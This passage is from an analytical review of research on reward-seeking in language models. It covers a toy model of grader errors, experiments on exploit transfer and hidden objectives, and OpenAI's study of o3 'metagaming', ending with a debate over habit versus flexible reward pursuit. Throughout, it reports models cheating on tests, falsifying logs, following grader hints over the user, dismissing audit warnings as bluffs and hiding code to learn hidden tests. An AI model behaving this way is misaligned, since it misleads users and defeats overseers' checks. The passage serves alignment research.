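starting propensity of each exploit / starting propensity of the reasoning

Many small grader errors can favor reasoning about the grader more than one large error does. Suppose a model initially tries each exploit in 1 attempt in 100 and reasons about the grader in 1 in 10,000. Reasoning then becomes common before the exploits only if there are at least 98 different errors. With a single error worth 0.5, the exploit reaches half of all attempts while reasoning is still at about 1 in 10,000. With 200 different errors worth 0.01 each, reasoning reaches half of all attempts while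 each exploit is still at about 2%.

The errors have to require different exploits. If one exploit works in all 200 environments, every success reinforces the same habit, in the sense used for the multiplication experiment, and reasoning about the grader loses the benefit it gets from variety. A thousand programming tasks whose tests all omit impossible dates would count as having one error.

The size of the errors matters again if the tokens used for reasoning lower the reward by some amount c. The advantage of reasoning is then g(1 − k) − c. With errors worth 0.01, a c of 0.01 cancels the whole advantage before training begins. If c is 0.001, reasoning keeps an advantage until the model uses the exploits in 90% of its other attempts. So the errors must be large enough to outweigh c and numerous enough for the reasoning to become common before the exploits do.

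The size of an error also matters in the essay's original version, where how fast a habit is learned does not depend on what the error is worth. Habits then close a small gap quickly. If the reasoning earns 0.6 instead of 0.9 in the earlier example, its advantage falls to a quarter of what it was, and the critical diversity rises from 59 to about 1,270. The claim about many small errors therefore depends on how habits are learned, which nobody has measured in this context.

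### What the model leaves out

The essay's equations don't account for the effort of reasoning about the grader, which affects its main hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In those equations, adding environments of the same kind multiplies the average skill gap but does not change its sign. If only 1% of environments have an exploitable error and the reasoning uses tokens in every environment, the average gap may be negative. More environments with the same mix would then discourage the reasoning faster. Adding accurately graded tasks could have the same effect, unless the model can tell which tasks are worth the effort.

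The commenter who asked for a drawback also argued for the opposite conclusion. Local skill has a drawback too, since the model has to learn it separately in each environment. If reward-seeking generalizes very well, it can deliver the same performance with much less learning, and training should arrive at it however rare it is at first. But if reward-seeking merely builds on local skill, the commenter argued, its benefits should not outweigh its drawback.

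The author considered something close to this second case in a footnote and expected it to help reward-seeking. If better habits also improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward, but better reasoning about reward does not improve habits, then habits can't catch up as easily. The two views are compatible, because any remaining gap is enough when there is no overhead, but the gap has to stay larger than the overhead when there is some. The main model leaves this out by assuming that the two skills do not affect each other.

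A skill gap can also arise without grader errors. If reasoning about the grader helps with honest work in many environments, training on varied environments could favor it even when the grader is always correct. For the same reason, a general strategy that wins in the model may not be reward-seeking. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes across environments.

No part of the model comes from data. The author says not to take its details too seriously and considers it hopelessly difficult to test its assumptions on existing training runs. He or she instead proposes small experiments in which researchers create skill gaps of known size, train a language model on each environment alone, and measure how far the reasoning and the habits carry over to the others. The researchers would then train on several environments together and check whether reward-seeking can win from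 a lower starting propensity.

Geodesic's toy model does not fill this gap, because it has only one task. Geodesic lists training on several tasks as an extension for others to work out.

### The behavioral selection model

*Physics of RL* quantifies part of an older idea, the behavioral selection model of Mallen and Shlegeris. They argue that a pattern of thinking gains influence over an AI model when the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen that pattern. They diagram what an action can cause, such as passing tests, earning reward and reaching deployment, and ask which motives would lead a model to act in ways that preserve those motives.

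Reward-seekers and schemers can do equally well by this standard, and so can a model with a set of narrow motives that together happen to earn full reward in training.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that training produces a patchwork of separate habits. When a model meets a new environment, it may have no suitable habit but still know what would earn reward there. Training then strengthens the general motive to seek reward. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text, because a general pattern is reinforced on more texts than a narrow one. *Physics of RL* makes the same argument in terms of transfer between environments.

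But they also think that narrow habits may be faster and more reliable. A few habits may be enough when developers use only a few reward functions, so it makes sense to estimate diversity by counting kinds of incentives instead of tasks. Developers also select models by means other than reward. For example, they might offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and not deploy it if it does. *Physics of RL* has no such selection step.

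The behavioral selection model explains qualitatively why variety and cost should matter, but it does not predict how many environments would need grader errors, or how large those errors would have to be, to favor reasoning about the grader.

### Does a way of thinking transfer between tasks?

Some experiments bear on the assumption that success in one environment changes what a model does in another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused to answer those labeled B. Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model chose each character about half the time.

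The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. The choice of Alice carried over to the same questions with label B, where accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The experiment shows that a choice of strategy can transfer, but it doesn't show that reasoning about a grader would, because the researchers had created both characters and trained the model to use each of them under both labels.

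*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found transfer between decisions about when to abandon a rule and switch to another action. In one run, the model never tried abandoning one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. How often the model tried switching at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether switching became common across the whole run mattered more. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it, but when it was rare, reinforcement learning could make the model worse.

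Exploits can also transfer to new tasks, which weakens the assumption that local skills help only where they were learned. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the arithmetic game cheated on LeetCode problems as well as on HumanEval, though less often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which models that succeeded at easy forms of gaming became more likely to exploit evaluators later. In some cases, models tampered with the reward itself without having been trained to.

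These results are hard to interpret with the toy model without knowing what transferred between tasks. If the models learned a broad habit of taking shortcuts, that habit carries over to new tasks and makes reasoning about the grader less necessary. If they learned to think about graders, that reasoning is what carries over.

Højmark and colleagues' method can partly separate these two explanations. They compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. When they changed what the models believed the grader preferred, the ordinary model's behavior shifted toward that preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86. They expect more reinforcement learning to have a similar effect, since tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. But they did not vary the number of environments or errors in this comparison,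 so it cannot show where a threshold lies.

### A model told about 52 errors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, trained a model on many different grader errors and tested it on others. The graders were reward models, which learn to imitate human judgments and then score responses in people's place.

The researchers invented 52 reward model errors and described them in documents that looked like ordinary web pages, papers and company memos. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and low scores to responses that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, which taught it about the errors but did not noticeably make it exploit them.

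They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. The simulated reward model had only those 47 errors, and the researchers removed any examples in which one of the other five could have applied. After training, the model exploited the five held-out errors much more often. One of them was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

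The model also exploited errors that it first read about in a prompt. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, including one about a newly discovered preference for blocks of code, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block for no good reason. To check whether it was copying any preference it read about, the researchers repeated the test with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The difference between the two tests was close to zero before the model learned to exploit errors, and it grew during that training.

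The model had learned to act on what it believed reward models liked. A set of 47 separate habits would not explain why it exploited the held-out errors, because training never rewarded it for doing so. *Physics of RL* predicts that training on varied environments will produce this kind of general strategy.

But the researchers supplied much of what the toy model leaves to chance. The documents described the errors, so the model did not have to discover them, and many of the documents presented them as findings of the same invented Oxford study. Without the documents, the model showed much less of this behavior. The examples made it try exploits from the beginning of reinforcement learning, though the general strategy also emerged without the examples. The model's beliefs about the 47 errors were also correct because the simulated reward model really had them, whereas a model in ordinary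 training would have to guess its grader's errors.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can generalize from some grader errors to others when it already knows about them. It does not show how many errors that takes, because the researchers always trained on 47. They repeated the experiment with two other choices of held-out errors and got similar results.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of errors alone does not determine the outcome. The team used the same documents with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to exploit 46 errors. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, instead of reinforcement learning. That model exploited the held-out errors too. One internal feature was active both when the model exploited several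 unrelated errors and when it read the documents describing them, but it also responded to technical topics such as chemistry.

When Sheshadri and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring responses, it did not generalize to the held-out errors. Both versions had read about the same errors and learned from responses that exploited them, but only the version that also saw lower-scoring alternatives learned the general strategy.

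## What training runs show when errors seldom pay

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the grader errors or chose tasks where exploits earned high reward. OpenAI's study of metagaming covers a real training run in which successful exploits seemed rare. The model still came to reason much more about how its work would be judged. Either a few errors were enough to favor this reasoning, or something other than errors favored it.

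### Metagaming during o3's training

The researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. They took the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation in the prompt. In an impossible coding task, for example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. Such reasoning counts even if it is wrong, and even if it doesn't settle whether the model is in training, in an evaluation or in real use.

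Metagaming increased on both hard engineering tasks and alignment evaluations, as measured by a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Some of the alignment evaluations gave the model a reason to lie or hide its abilities. One kind of metagaming, remarks about being in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. This stretch of training included no alignment environments, so the increase must have come from training on other tasks.

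When the researchers asked the model directly to tell evaluations from real use, it did not do significantly better than before. They take this as a sign that its inclination to think about evaluations had changed more than its ability to recognize them.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase either. In the Log Falsification evaluation, the model records readings that exceed a required threshold and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this evaluation while the reasoning token count stayed roughly flat. However, thoughts about oversight may have displaced useful thoughts about the task, and the evaluation applied no length penalty.

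Metagaming also depended on the incentives. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training, but not in a control version where a score below the threshold blocked deployment. If the model is this selective in training, it does this reasoning in fewer episodes, which reduces the average number of tokens the reasoning adds per episode.

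By the end of this stretch, o3 more often wrote about "reward" and searched its files for a grader. It also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review, so a word search would have missed some of the reasoning.

Over the same period, OpenAI observed a consistently very low rate of successful reward hacking across all its training environments, though the post gives no figure. The researchers also ran some of the tests on which Anthropic's reward-hacking models had behaved badly, and found no misaligned behavior. On many alignment evaluations, however, o3's rate of misaligned actions was high throughout or increased.

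Later training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities run with the released o3.

| Evaluation | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Question-answering test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
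| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The fall in Log Falsification could mean that the model became honest for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its metagaming. The researchers could not yet tell which. They also suggested that alignment training might leave metagaming in place, because a model that guesses wrongly about what earns reward may find it easier to adjust the guess than to stop guessing. In the break-even inequality, a misfire would then reduce future misfires without making reasoning about the grader less common.

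Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns sampled from ChatGPT. The two rates are not comparable because the samples came from different models.

### A hint about the reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy environment that tests more directly whether a model will follow the grader rather than the user. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but metadata apparently left in the prompt by accident describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint from the capabilities run reasons about the conflict and answers 4.

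The researchers tried many versions of this task on an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3. Changes in wording had a large effect, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two. It sometimes did so even after the prompt explained that using the hint would be misaligned. Warnings about audits only partly reduced the behavior. When the prompt promised that people would read the model's reasoning if it used the hint, the model sometimes decided this was a bluff.

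In another version, the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded it step by step in its reasoning and then followed it. That is a lot of reasoning for a one-number answer, and a steep length penalty would outweigh the reward. Training had evidently not discouraged the model from using tokens to find out what earns reward.

The hint could also be wrong. If the real grader checks the user's request, a model that trusts the metadata fails an easy task. The late checkpoint's tendency to follow the hint anyway suggests that misleading hints were uncommon in its training, or that following them seldom lowered its reward much. But the researchers warn that these results are hard to interpret. The model repeatedly considers nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, including that its designers want it to find the trick.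 The toy environment shows which reading the model comes to favor but doesn't establish why.

### Giving models opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the grader increasingly influenced o3's behavior during the same run. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents that describe what someone prefers but never show an AI model acting on that preference, so the model has no example to imitate. If they had stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the model might have disbelieved it or recognized that it was being tested.

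A single new belief would be hard to interpret, because a model that learns that its grader likes a coding style may infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. For example, one copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotation marks and users want double ones, while another copy learns the reverse. For a feature f, they calculate

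gap = logit R(grader wants f, other authority does not) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader does not)

R is the share of outputs that have the feature, and logit R is its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means the model follows the grader.

In the promise-breaking experiment described earlier, the late checkpoint's gap is 4.2, so its beliefs changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 68. The early checkpoint's gap is 0.75, a factor of about 2. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one in a version of Log Falsification.

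The main experiment used three harmless choices of Python style, so the model had no moral reason to prefer either option. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing every combination took 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with an estimated probability of nearly 100% in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

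Results on individual evaluations were less consistent. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise-breaking environment, but on coding tasks built around a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users was only 17%. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' content more often in its reasoning. The researchers think this explains part but not all of the overall increase.

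To check the method, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model already did. The researchers attribute this more to incomplete training than to the method.

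They also tested two models that the AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The effect on gpt-oss-120b was the large one described earlier. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose only from 2 to 15 percentage points. This fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned reward hacking less strongly, but it also shows that models that cheat on tests do not always respond strongly to their beliefs about the grader.

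The study gives good evidence that o3 became more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. It does not show how much reward this earned or how many errors the grader made during the run. The evidence of a trend comes from one run of one model family.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest solutions, so training may make thoughts about tests more common even when the exploits they suggest are never rewarded. The researchers selected honest solutions from ten answers to each problem and kept 146 after further filtering and manual checks.

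The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces but recognized that one of the tests was wrong in only 20%. The researchers read ten traces at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. In one of the suspicious traces, the model considered working around the wrong test before giving a correct solution.

Fine-tuning other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions increased cheating by GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often. Every model still cheated more than it did after fine-tuning on the same solutions with the original instruction to pass the tests. The effect therefore did not depend entirely on a model learning from its own text.

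This result is only loosely comparable to o3's training. The fine-tuning involved no reward, so no attempt had a positive or negative advantage. The original prompt had also asked the model to focus on the tests, and fine-tuning with that prompt removed taught the model to do so without being asked. OpenAI describes no similar change of prompt in the o3 run. The researchers agreed with readers that training on the answers alone would be a valuable way to test whether the reasoning caused the cheating.

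### Why metagaming might have increased

A low rate of successful hacks does not by itself rule out that rare errors were enough to favor reasoning about the grader. Suppose all successful hacks come from this reasoning, and the model uses every exploit it finds. The rate of hacks is then p·f·h, where p is the share of episodes with the reasoning. If hacks occur in one episode in 1,000 and the reasoning in 2% of episodes, f·h is 5%. With g at 0.5, the reasoning gains an average of 0.025 each time the model uses it. If there were no misfires, that would offset 500 tokens at the placeholder rate of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens.

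Rare errors explain the reasoning less well as it spreads. If the reasoning appears in 20% of episodes and hacks still occur in one episode in 1,000, f·h is 0.5%. The average gain then falls to 0.0025, enough to offset 50 tokens of reasoning. If the reasoning raised reward mainly through hacks, successful hacks should have become more common as it spread, unless developers were fixing graders along the way. OpenAI describes the rate as very low throughout, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but we can't tell how much without figures. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could also have enlarged small gains, but OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

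**The reasoning may have helped in correctly graded episodes.** This benefit is the b term, and it does not require grader errors. On a hard engineering task, for example, thinking about hidden tests might lead a model to handle more unusual inputs. Metagaming increased on engineering evaluations, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not report whether attempts with metagaming scored higher.

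Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on reward by suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader while the model worked on training tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that this changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. Most of the affected behaviors were habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged. If developers wanted those habits, the representation had helped the model earn reward under accurate grading; otherwise, the lost reward came from small grader errors that may have been very common. Anthropic also chose tasks with a high risk of exploitation, so the experiment does not show how much the representation helps where the grading is sound.

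**Some hacks may have gone unobserved.** OpenAI reports only the rate of hacks that it observed. Early and late o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. A researcher on the metagaming study has also said that the released o3 exploits its graders in practice. The clean results on Anthropic's tests for broader misalignment are only weak evidence against widespread hacking, since a model could learn narrow exploits without behaving badly elsewhere.

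Small exploits would be especially easy to miss. A monitor might catch a rewritten test file but not a report that makes mediocre work sound slightly better. The reward from many such exploits could favor reasoning about the grader even if none of them were counted as successful hacks.

Reasoning about the grader could conceivably have spread without increasing reward, given the fine-tuning result with GPT-4o-mini. But chance alone is a poor explanation for repeated increases, because in ordinary reinforcement learning, remarks with no effect on reward should become more common in some runs and less common in others. OpenAI also saw metagaming increase in more recent runs, and unwritten reasoning about graders grew during Claude Fable 5's training.

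Reasoning about the grader could still have accompanied a useful behavior without contributing to it. For instance, a model that checks its work more carefully might also mention the tests more often. In the contrasting-beliefs study, changing the model's beliefs changed what it did, which suggests that thoughts about the grader were not only a side effect. But a belief can influence behavior without increasing reward. Reasoning that increased reward on coding tasks could also have spread to alignment evaluations, where it didn't increase reward.

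Reasoning about the grader seems more likely to have increased because it helps with honestly graded work and exploits small, common grader biases than because it finds rare, large exploits. Either of the first two benefits could raise reward in many episodes while the number of successful hacks stays low. This explanation is tentative because OpenAI did not publish the reward comparison that would test it.

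### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Researchers could first audit the graders on a random sample of training tasks and sort the tasks by whether they contain an exploitable error. They could then let the model attempt each task until it begins to reason about the grader, and run two sets of continuations from that point. The model would keep the reasoning in one set and return to the task in the other. Scoring both sets with the training grader would show how the reasoning affects reward, and a stricter audit would look for missed hacks.

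| Explanation | Effect on reward where grading is sound | Effect on reward where there is an exploitable error | Hacks found by the stricter audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare errors were enough | None or negative | Positive and large | Few |
| The reasoning helped with honest work | Positive | Not decisive | Few |
| Hacks went unobserved | None or negative | Positive | Many |
| The habit spread without paying | None | None | Few |

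More than one explanation could be true, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their signs. Comparing attempts that happen to contain reasoning about the grader with those that don't would be less reliable, because a model may think about its grader mainly when a task is hard.

Removing written reasoning would not remove every thought about the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. On the evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Researchers would therefore also need to suppress the model's internal representation of the grader, as Anthropic did, and do so on tasks with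 sound graders.

A test that takes more compute is to restart training from an early checkpoint with the known grader errors fixed. If metagaming rose as quickly as before, those errors were not necessary for the rise. If it rose much more slowly, they probably contributed, even if the model seldom exploited them obviously.

### Habits or flexible pursuit of reward

A critic of the metagaming study, who uses recent OpenAI and Anthropic models for everyday programming, argues that much of the odd behavior people see in those models is fixed habit. The critic's test is whether a model changes its methods when it learns that they no longer work. A model pursuing a judge's approval should change them, while a habit will continue.

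The critic's example is Claude Fable 5's mannered prose. A user can convince the model that a phrase meant to sound honest or appealing has the opposite effect, and the model can explain why, but then it does the same thing again. The critic suspects that a judge model in training rewarded such phrases so uniformly that Claude never had to consider the reader. If so, the style would be a separately learned exploit.

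The critic thinks some reward-related behavior is different. In tests with a clear score, some models adapt their exploits as they go. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Yet the critic had never seen it cheat in everyday work. The critic hypothesizes that models recognize situations that resemble graded episodes and pursue reward mainly there.

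The critic also objects that the definition of metagaming depends on a boundary between the situation in a prompt and the oversight outside it, but a prompt rarely shows where its author draws that boundary. One author may see grading as an obvious part of the task, while another may find any thought about it suspicious. A model can't tell which view the author holds without thinking about the author's intentions, which may itself count as metagaming.

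A co-author of the metagaming study replied that evidence for flexible behavior has been accumulating across models, and pointed to the contrasting-beliefs study as a rigorous test of this. The co-author also thought that the critic gave too much weight to personal experience, since other users regularly see models exploit tests in ordinary coding. The study had never claimed that metagaming was harmful in itself or that models cheat all the time.

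The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, finds the contrasting-beliefs study interesting, and says the idea about graded episodes is untested. The critic also finds it plausible that other users often see reward hacking. The co-author concedes that metagaming is a loose concept, that one confusing transcript needed more explanation, and that current tools for studying this reasoning are crude. The co-author also thinks it is reasonable to say that reward-seeking is more habitual in some contexts than others and probably weaker in ordinary use.

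They still disagree about how much of the behavior in ordinary use is habit. A controlled test would give a model the same task with and without a visible score. The critic tried this informally and found that Claude models tried to maximize a visible score but used better judgment when they received the same criteria as guidance. Another reader suggested that supervision matters more than the appearance of grading, because models seem to misbehave most in long runs that nobody checks. An experiment would therefore have to vary the score and the amount of supervision separately.

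Even if the critic is right about ordinary use, that would be little evidence about whether reasoning about the grader increases reward in training. Every episode of reinforcement learning has a grader, so a model that reasons about the grader only in graded episodes could still do so throughout its training. Good behavior in everyday work would show only that the reasoning had not spread there.
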